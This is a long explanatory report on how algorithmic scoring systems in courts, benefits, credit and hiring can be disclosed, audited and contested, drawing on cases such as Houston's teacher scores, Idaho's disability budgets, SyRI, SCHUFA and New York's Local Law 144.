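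According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers received a general account of the method, a list of the students linked to them, and the share of each student's teaching that the district credited to them. The software company SAS withheld its equations and code even from the district, which admitted that it never checked the scores. An expert for the teachers had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the results.

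A teacher could not have verified her score with the equations alone. She would also have needed everyone's data, because each score depended on the results of other teachers' students. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores. A public formula is most useful to an individual when the score depends only on facts about that individual, as a PSA score does.

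Houston argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Wisconsin's court had accepted a similar argument. But the Texas judge, Stephen Smith, did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard a score the district used to identify ineffective teachers. He found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He reasoned that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not then use the scores for decisions that put jobs at stake.

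The teachers did not have to prove that their scores were wrong, because the legal problem was that they could not check them. Smith let this claim proceed to trial without making a final judgment on it. He dismissed three others, in which the teachers argued that the scores were irrational, that the standard was too vague and that the district had treated teachers unequally. He wrote that even if all their criticisms of the method were right, the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. On this reasoning, a teacher may be entitled to check that her score was calculated correctly, even if the method measures her teaching badly.

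The district settled. *Federal Suit Settlement*, from the Houston teachers' national union, the AFT, reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them, and that it paid $237,000 towards legal costs. The AFT says this ended the practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

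### Idaho's disability budgets

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disclosure exposed serious faults. Idaho uses a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. In 2011 it cut many of them, by as much as 42% according to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, officials called the formula a trade secret. The ACLU's Richard Eppink recalled in an interview for *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017) that a judge ordered them to disclose it within a couple of weeks of the lawsuit.

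The formula was simple and, like CNAF's earlier score, was opaque only because the agency kept it secret. An assessor recorded the person's needs, and a spreadsheet started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described part of one woman's calculation. It started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving a subtotal of $30,167.94 before the remaining items.

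Reading those amounts did not reveal their flaws. The ACLU spent about $50,000 on experts to examine the formula and its data, and its lawyers questioned officials under oath. They learned that the state had started with 3,512 records but its software could use only 733. Many of the others had unmatched identity numbers, missing assessments or absurd values, such as a $24 million budget for one person. The court puts the unused share at 66%, but its own counts give 79%.

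The state also knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. It had never checked how many people received too little, though its own staff estimated that the tool gave up to 10% or 15% of people an inadequate budget. Before the state abolished human review of the budgets, reviewers raised 62% of those they looked at.

In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the state's budget tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their right to due process. The outcome therefore depended on the formula, and especially on how the state had built and neglected it. Disclosure had helped the lawyers find these problems. When Winmill awarded them about $400,000 in interim fees, he wrote that understanding the tool had been crucial to the arguments they had won.

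Winmill ruled that keeping an assessment booklet secret was a separate violation. Assessors used the booklet, which had about 20 pages, to score a person's abilities and behaviour, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at the questions and answers but not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. Winmill pointed out that this made it impossible to prove a mistake in the booklet. Because the publisher feared that copying would reduce its sales, he suggested releasing only the relevant pages, under a court order to keep them confidential.

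Many of the people affected could not have used either document without help. About 39% had no legal guardian or conservator. One service coordinator testified that none of her clients could handle an appeal without help and that most could not read the notice of their budget. Officials gave no reasons when they rejected a first request for review, and the hearing officer at the next stage had no power to change a budget. Winmill ordered the state to plan how it would find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut. He also ordered it to define the "health and safety" test for raising a budget, and to improve the tool and test it regularly.

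The claimants lost one argument even though they had the formula. They argued that the rules limiting budgets discriminated on their face against people with developmental disabilities, but Winmill found that comparable programmes had limits too.

Fixing the system has taken far longer than winning the case. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) shows that the state was still choosing a new assessment in September 2025, five years after the deadline it had agreed to. In 2023 the court ruled against secrecy again, because the state planned to adopt a different assessment and withhold its manual. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that the judge allowed either conditional disclosure of the manual or independent assessors who had access to it and could testify. An independent assessor may be the better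 remedy for someone who could not use the manual herself.

### The SyRI judgment

In 2020, civil liberties groups and a trade union won a Dutch court case over System Risk Indication (SyRI) without seeing its risk model. SyRI allowed authorities to combine government records on benefits, taxes, housing and other matters, and to flag people as possible fraudsters. The government kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that people might otherwise adapt their behaviour, and it did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them.

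On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The claimants had also objected that authorities used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. The court did not find that the system discriminated, but it saw a risk that it might and held that nobody could check whether the state had dealt with that risk. In Wisconsin the same lack of information had mostly hurt the defendant, because he had to prove his case.

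### European rights to an explanation and to contest

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as public bodies. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate directive with weaker rights covers police and criminal justice, so the GDPR helps borrowers and benefit claimants more than defendants.

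EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Credit agencies could once avoid this rule by saying that they only supplied a score, and banks by saying that their staff made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ended this in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had told a woman who was refused a loan what her score was and roughly how it worked, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It did not examine SCHUFA's formula, and it left the German court to decide whether national law permitted the practice. A lender whose staff give a score real but modest weight may still fall outside the rule.

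*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Simply giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be, because she could not easily understand either.

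A point table with the person's own values filled in would probably meet this standard, but a lender with an opaque model could also meet it with a few what-if statements. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that €300 more in monthly income would have secured the loan. She can check whether it recorded her income correctly, but she does not learn how much her postcode counted or whether people in other districts needed less income. The right is therefore more useful for contesting a decision than an instrument.

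If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests in that case. National law cannot let secrecy prevail as a general rule. Private review protects the company, but a judge who reads the formula without the applicant may not know which facts about the applicant are wrong. Winmill's approach in Idaho gives the material to the person who does know, under an order to keep it confidential. Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, argues that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege at all, because it harms defendants and isn't needed to protect owners' interests.

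Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. People significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the decision's main elements and the AI system's role in it, if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes credit scoring, public benefits and some criminal risk assessments. The decision need not be fully automated, so the article could cover advisory scores that the GDPR misses, but it does not include a right to have the decision reviewed.

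Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The right to explanation is in a different chapter from those duties, but the delay also appears to cover the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until December 2027. The amendment did not change Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

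Freedom-of-information law can give the public more information than these personal rights do. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency group, the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The government had objected, citing intellectual property and security. BOSCO applies legal criteria instead of estimating risk, so any difference between its code and the law is a mistake, and Civio had already reported that the program was turning down people who qualified. Civio did not have to be a rejected applicant to obtain the code, and it can look for errors that affect everyone.

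### Why some challenges succeeded

How heavily officials relied on a score mattered at least as much as how much of the formula the challenger could see. Idaho's spreadsheet set the budget, and Houston had targets for removing teachers with low scores, but the judge in Loomis said the score had made no difference to the sentence. SCHUFA's duties also depend on how heavily lenders rely on its scores. An operator can therefore make a score harder to challenge by calling it advisory, even if officials usually follow it.

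The US claimants did better when they argued that a score was unreliable or that they could not check it than when they argued that it treated groups unfairly. Loomis lost on gender, Houston's teachers on equal protection and Idaho's claimants on discrimination. None of them presented a comparison of error rates between racial groups in court. These were particular legal claims, and a claimant with evidence of unequal results might do better under a different statute.

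Some defendants win their cases without seeing how the software used against them works. Washington Monthly reports that a Pennsylvania judge refused Michael Robinson, who was charged with two murders, the source code of the software that had linked his DNA to a bandanna found near the scene, but the jury acquitted him. Seeing the formula would help other people little. ProPublica reports that Louisiana's parole tool, TIGER, ignores prisoners' efforts to rehabilitate themselves and focuses on factors they cannot change. Even if the state explains the calculation clearly, a prisoner whose record is accurate has no entry to correct.

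Reported cases are a poor sample of all disputes. Idaho's claimants could share the cost of experts among about 4,000 people, and Houston's teachers had a union, but a borrower who is refused a small loan has no reason to spend $50,000 finding out why. When a clerk corrects an error in a point table, the dispute never reaches court, so judgments probably understate how much readable formulas help with small mistakes. Judgments also leave out people who received wrong scores from secret formulas and never had any reason to suspect a mistake.

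## How auditability is assessed

Auditability is how far someone other than the operator can test claims about a system. It depends largely on what the operator hands over and on how many cases there are to examine. An audit can find wrong or unfair scores that nobody has complained about, because the auditor examines many people's scores together.

### From a claim to a result

Suppose a county states that its risk instrument has equal false positive rates in two groups of defendants. The auditor first decides how large a gap to tolerate, before seeing any results. One option is to tolerate no more inequality than existed before the county adopted the instrument.

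She then asks for each person's score, group and later arrests, but not for the formula. She draws a random sample from each group of people the county has scored. As with the PSA's data, detained defendants are missing, so her result covers only people judges released. Finally, she compares the two groups' false positive rates and works out how much of the gap could be due to chance.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the number of cases this takes. Suppose the true false positive rates are 30% in group A and 20% in group B, and the auditor tolerates no gap at all. If she takes equal numbers of people without a new arrest from each group, the number she needs per group is:

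(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point gap. The second bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance from sample to sample. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so smaller gaps take far more cases to detect.

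To detect a ten-point gap, she has to pull more than 290 files per group, because only people without a new arrest count towards a false positive rate. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B are arrested again, she needs about 580 files from A and 415 from B, or roughly 1,000 in all. To detect a five-point gap, between 25% and 20%, she would need about 1,090 people without a new arrest in each group instead of 290. If only one defendant in ten belongs to group A and she samples everyone at random, even the ten-point gap takes about 3,500 files. The 4,570 cases in PRA's study of Pennington County would be enough for that, but a smaller county might need years to accumulate enough cases.

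Even an audit of the planned size gives only a rough estimate. If the auditor finds a 10-point gap with 290 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. With only 100 people per group, she would miss a real 10-point gap more than six times in ten, so a county could not fairly cite that result as proof of fairness. Singh and colleagues suggest that an operator who wants to show that a model is fair should start by assuming it is unfair and test whether the data rule that out.

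Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calculates how extreme the outcomes in a group of a given size must be before an auditor can call them biased. For example, if a lender refuses 60% of all applicants, all five members of a group would be refused by chance about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. Even if the lender were refusing every member of that group on purpose, these figures alone would not prove it.

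Larger datasets allow an auditor to search for the groups an instrument treats worst. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) checked every combination of race, sex and age band among 6,781 people scored by COMPAS. It looked for false positive rates at least five points above the average and flagged nearly every group under 25. Among Black defendants, the high false positive rates were concentrated in the young. This fits Rudin and colleagues' argument that age explains much of the racial gap. The audit found the pattern without using COMPAS's formula.

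### What each level of access can reveal

Auditors can have very different kinds of access to an instrument.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Past scores and outcomes, with group labels | Unequal error rates or selection rates among real people | The cause of a gap, or how a new version will behave |
| Freedom to submit test cases | Whether changing one fact changes the score | Whether predictions come true, or what happens in cases nobody tried |
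| The formula or model weights | Every input and, if the formula is short, its effect | Whether the running software follows the formula |
| Training data and design records | Who is missing from the data and what the developer chose to predict | What officials do with the score |
| Observation of use | Data-entry mistakes, overrides and how far officials rely on the score | Faults inside the formula |

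An auditor can have the kind of access in a lower row of the table without having the kinds above it. Anyone can read the PSA's published formula and calculate scores for as many invented defendants as they like, which gives them two of the five kinds. They need a county's cooperation to see past scores and outcomes or to watch a judge use a score.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue that auditors who can only submit inputs and read the outputs will miss serious problems. Auditors usually cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. A system may pass simple tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning is still biased. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also adjust the outputs for those cases and leave the flaw in place. Casper and colleagues add that post-hoc explanations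 can mislead an auditor.

Trying every input is feasible for a short questionnaire, as the Dutch inspectors showed with OxRec.

*Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), by a practising auditor, disputes every limit the paper lists. The auditor uses all the available historical data, which show how a system treated actual people, instead of inventing test cases. In their view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and the engineers who will fix it should find the cause, because someone who did both jobs would have a reason to look only for problems they could fix. The auditor also sees no need to examine a system's reasoning if it consistently passes a range of tests for discrimination.

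That reply is strong for an instrument with a long record of use, since most complaints about fairness concern how officials have treated real people. But it relies on companies supplying their data or regulators forcing them to, and a new version of an instrument has no record to examine. The bank that scores everyone on neighbourhood alone could pass a calibration test every year, though a comparison of selection rates would flag it.

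Finding the cause also matters for accountability. Casper and colleagues point out that design records let auditors trace a problem to a particular decision by the developer and see how the developer responded to its own test results. Without those records, an auditor might prove that a score is unequal and still not know who is responsible.

Operators often refuse deeper access to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection that prevents copying, which they compare to nuclear inspections and financial audits. Auditors could then examine a secret formula thoroughly, but the public would have to trust their report. If the formula is public, other people can repeat the audit of the formula themselves.

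### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

The strongest case for auditing from records comes from American hospitals, where health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one that was typical of tools affecting millions of people. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the system automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was at or above the 97th percentile. It flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for a possible place, depending on their doctor's input.

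The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same priority.

The algorithm predicted health-care costs rather than illness. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients because of unequal access to care. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Black patients' recorded costs were similar to those of healthier white patients. An auditor who checked the scores only against costs could have concluded that the algorithm treated the groups alike. The researchers found the bias when they used a better measure of need.

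Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Most proposals to adjust a few weights would produce a far smaller change.

The researchers needed patients' scores, health records and race for the comparison, but not a readable formula. To explain the gap, they also needed a design record of what the developer had chosen to predict. A short public formula for predicting costs could have produced the same unfairness, and a reader who checked every weight might have missed it, because the weights would not show how much care Black patients had gone without.

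According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the findings come from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. The method also depends on a good independent measure of what matters. Hospitals record illnesses as well as costs, but courts have no comparable record of crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

### New York City's mandatory audits

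Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year, to publish a summary of the results, and to notify candidates. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Some hiring tools are not risk instruments because they don't predict a specific event, but the law shows what happens when a government makes audits compulsory.

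The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and each sex that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although other discrimination laws apply. The audit compares only selection rates and doesn't measure whether the tool rejected people who would have done the job well.

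For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but men hold all of the top 20 places. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity, but an employer that interviews the top 20 will interview no women.

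Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look through the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each judges for itself whether the law applies. As a result, the public cannot distinguish an employer that ignored the law from one that had nothing to report, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

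The published audits also have serious gaps. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. About three-quarters of the reports used data on real candidates, but the law lets auditors pool data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the company that posted the report. Another 16% used "test data". In some of these, the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function, so the reports gave no evidence of how the tool treats applicants.

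In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the impact ratios. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 40 of the 100 known women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the amount of missing data could have been below 0.8. The true results are uncertain even under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, because 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

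Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the audits they saw reported ratios above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Part of the difference comes from how the audits were counted, since an audit may contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Wright and colleagues also point out that employers can choose not to publish a bad result, so neither figure measures how fair hiring tools in the city are overall.

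Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible ones. Enforcement relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency.

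The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. It has since gained money, staff and a research division, and has made algorithmic decisions a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). More inspectors could find more missing reports but would not fix the median test or the missing data.

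Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the law also doesn't specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, or whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Most employers rent their tools, and Wright and colleagues report that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's model and training data. A legal duty to audit therefore doesn't make an opaque tool auditable unless the law also requires the vendor to open its records to the auditor.

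### What public registers add

New York keeps no central collection of these audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. Several companies also appeared to publish the same underlying analysis without saying so. The researchers recommend that employers submit every audit to a public repository, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data. An auditor could then follow a tool from year to year and see which employers share it.

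Public algorithm registers usually contain less than that. They list and describe the systems that government bodies use, so a journalist or lawyer can learn that a tool exists and which agency to ask about it. On its page in the Dutch national register, the probation organisation Reclassering Nederland explains that it considers openness about its algorithms important and that its staff always make the decisions. Nobody could have found OxRec's swapped formulas from a statement like that.

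A register is also only as complete as the reports that agencies send in. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). The city's technology office responded to criticism from the state comptroller by noting that its latest annual report, in March 2026, listed a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies are using more tools, reporting more honestly, or both. Finding out would require comparing the list with the agencies' contracts and software.

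### Auditing language models that rank people

A language model that ranks job applicants has no point table to publish. It uses billions of weights to turn the text of an application and the employer's instructions into a score, and a lawyer would learn nothing from reading those weights. New York's definition of a hiring tool is broad enough to include such a model if the employer relies on it heavily. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that American and European laws are often vague about what auditing an AI means.

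Submitting test cases is more useful here than for many older instruments, because an auditor can submit the same candidate twice. Suppose she makes two versions of each of 1,000 real CVs, one with a typically white name and one with a typically Black name. The model advances 300 of the versions with white names and 270 of those with Black names. In 60 pairs it advances only the version with the white name, and in 30 only the version with the Black name. If race made no difference, those 90 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about twice in 1,000 audits. With two separate groups of applicants, she would need about 3,500 people in each to have a good chance of detecting the same three-point gap.

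The result applies only to the jobs, names and instructions she tested. Adding one sentence to an employer's instructions may change the rankings, and a vendor may replace the model without telling anyone. The model may also score the same CV differently each time, so she should submit each version several times. Names can suggest age or social class as well as race. She would need performance records, not just paired CVs, to tell whether the people the model ranks higher turn out to be better employees.

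Access to the model's internal workings could supplement these tests. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model tailors its answers to a user's politics. She can only collect examples by submitting questions. If she examines the model's internal activity and finds no detectable trace of the user's politics, she has stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on them. She could run the same check for an applicant's race. A clear trace would not prove discrimination, though, because a model can encode a fact about someone without using it in the score. She would still need the paired CVs, and she could audit decisions about real applicants only if the employer had kept its instructions to the model, the version number and every score.

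## How contestability is assessed

Contestability is how far an affected person can obtain grounds for disputing a decision, a forum to hear the dispute, and a remedy if she wins. An audit may not give her those grounds, since it might show that a lender wrongly refuses one applicant in ten without showing which ones. Researchers have mostly studied the grounds, particularly whether the explanations operators already give are useful to someone who wants a decision reversed.

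### What a counterfactual explanation can expose

A counterfactual explanation is a what-if statement, such as "you would have been approved if your income had been $5,000 higher". It is easy to produce and understand, and it doesn't reveal the formula. Huang and Grote consider how much it helps people challenge a past decision.

A counterfactual that helps an applicant with recourse is usually not the one she needs to challenge a decision. Recourse advice has to mention something she can change, such as her savings, while grounds for complaint often involve things she cannot, such as her age or race. A lender that sends everyone one piece of practical advice will therefore tend to leave out what a challenger needs. Justifying the instrument as a whole requires evidence of how well it has worked for everyone, which neither kind of counterfactual provides.

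Huang and Grote describe several ways a decision can be wrong, of which discrimination is the most familiar. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and an algorithm that used personality test scores rejected him. If a higher score would have got him an interview, that counterfactual is essential to his case. He would also have to show that his illness lowered his score and had no bearing on the work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support this. A statement that he would have got the interview if he had been white would need much less support.

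It can be hard to get the counterfactual that reveals discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Three suspected traits give seven combinations to check, and six give 63. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can avoid the embarrassing ones. Dana can rule out any direct effect of race at once because the PSA's published formula does not count race, although she would still have to consider proxies.

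A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun, but would not have if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often lack iron, and iron deficiency can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual about his diet reveals the faulty reasoning only to someone who knows about both conditions. The prediction may still be right, because thalassaemia can itself cause fatigue.

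Counterfactual explanations are least effective at revealing clerical errors. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debts wrongly. She would notice the mistake if the bank told her she needed a debt-to-income ratio below a limit that she already meets. But the bank might instead tell her that she needed more savings or a smaller loan. Showing her the record would be simpler and more reliable.

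Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own what-if scenarios on the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the field. They would limit the number of scenarios, because someone with enough results could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Publishing the formula removes the concern about reconstruction, but someone like Yaojun would still need the caseworker's help.

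### Wrong about the person or wrong about the facts

A lender cannot know in advance who will repay, so it relies on facts such as income and debts. Freiesleben and colleagues separate what the lender is aiming for from what it can know and what it actually does. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, let x be the true facts about her, and let τ be the lender's cut-off:

- Right about the person: approve if y = 1
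- Right about the facts: approve if P(y = 1 | x) > τ
- What the lender does: approve if its model's estimate, based on the facts in its records, is above τ

A lender can estimate an applicant's chance of repaying correctly and still refuse someone who would have repaid. Suppose the cut-off is an 80% chance of repaying, and 1,000 applicants each have a 70% chance. The lender refuses them all, though about 700 would have repaid. By its own standards it has made no mistake, because it accepted the risk of refusing people who would repay when it chose the cut-off. It does make a mistake if it refuses an applicant whose true chance is 85% because an inaccurate model or record led it to estimate 75%.

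An applicant can rarely prove that she would have repaid a loan she never received, so most disputes have to be about the facts. Explanations are of limited help in these disputes. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, but this inconsistency does not show that the refusal was wrong, because the mistake may have been approving the larger loan. The tree was also less accurate than simply approving everyone, which would have been correct for 70% of the test applicants, while the tree was correct for 68%.

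An example adapted from one of theirs shows how this happens. Suppose a lender requires at least a 50% chance of repayment, and its model's estimate is double the true chance for anyone below that cut-off. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40%, and the lender refuses her. An almost identical applicant, with a true chance of 26%, gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The first applicant can fairly complain that the lender treated two similar people differently, but it should have refused them both.

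Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and Anchors, two other common kinds of post-hoc explanation. LIME estimates whether each fact pushes the score up or down for people similar to the applicant. Anchors looks for a few facts that almost always produce the same result among such people. If either explanation conflicts with common sense, and common sense is right, the conflict proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant, and most models are wrong somewhere.

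An odd weight in a published formula has the same limitation when used as evidence about one decision, but it is much better evidence against the instrument. Someone contesting the scoring rule only has to show that it scores people incorrectly, whether or not she is one of them.

### One refused loan and three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify stronger grounds for reversing a decision: wrong inputs, conflicting predictions from equally good models, and relevant facts the model left out. Suppose Priya wants a loan from a lender that publishes its scorecard and approves anyone with at least eight points.

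| Fact | Points available | Priya's record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years or more in current job | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Missed payments in past two years | None: 4; one: 2; more: 0 | Two | 0 |
| Debts below a third of income | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| **Total** | **10** | | **6** |

**Wrong inputs.** One of the missed payments belongs to another woman with the same name. Correcting this gives Priya eight points, so she should get the loan. The lender could reply that its scorecard may be wrong about her even with the right inputs, but that would call into question the model it uses for everyone. A published formula helps a great deal here because Priya can check whether the correction changes the result. If the lender had recorded three missed payments and she could disprove only one, she would still have six points and the result wouldn't change. With an opaque instrument, she would have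 to ask the lender to rerun the score, as Glenn Rodríguez had to ask his prison. Either way, she needs to see her own record.

**Conflicting predictions.** Now suppose both missed payments are hers. The lender could have built many equally accurate models from the same data. It tries 100 of them, and 65 refuse her while 35 approve. If approval is the correct decision, 65 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 35 are. A lender that picked one at random therefore had at least a 35% chance of picking a model that is wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general rule:

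chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

They argue that lenders should report this disagreement between models to applicants. Disagreement is a good reason to review a decision, but a weaker reason to reverse it than an incorrect input. The rule describes how unreliable the lender's choice of model was for Priya, but her refusal may still have been correct. Agreement would not prove much either, because 100 models built from the same biased records can all make the same mistake.

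The published scorecard is one of the 100 models. Priya can see from it that she is two points short, and models tend to give different results for people near the cut-off, so she has reason to ask about the others. But she would need the lender's data to build them. The lender might answer that it chose this scorecard because people can check it by hand. Although that is a good reason to use the scorecard, it isn't evidence that the scorecard is right about her.

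**Overlooked facts.** Priya has paid her rent on time for six years, but the scorecard does not include rent. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more facts cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the lender interprets all of them perfectly. In practice, the lender has no estimate of how much a good rent record matters, so Priya has to persuade someone that hers should count. She can use the formula to show that her score does not already reflect her rent, but not to show how many points six years of rent should be worth. Considering extra evidence also risks unfairness, since people with good advice are more likely to know what to send.

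### Where a challenge breaks down

Good grounds achieve little if nobody has to listen. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- **Opacity:** the person gets no reason for the decision.
- **Explanation without evidence:** she gets a reason but cannot check it.
- **Evidence without a forum:** she can show a mistake, but nobody will hear her.
- **A forum without standards:** reviewers can decide however they like.
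- **Standards without remedies:** she wins and nothing changes.

A published formula solves much of the first problem and, if Priya can also see her own record, part of the second. It doesn't help with the other three. Rodríguez's complaint about his form failed at the last stage.

Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms, dating from 2012 to 2025. In the disputes that had ended, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those who obtained none won one of 11. The quality of the operator's explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with evidence won 94% of cases both when the explanation was detailed and when there was none.

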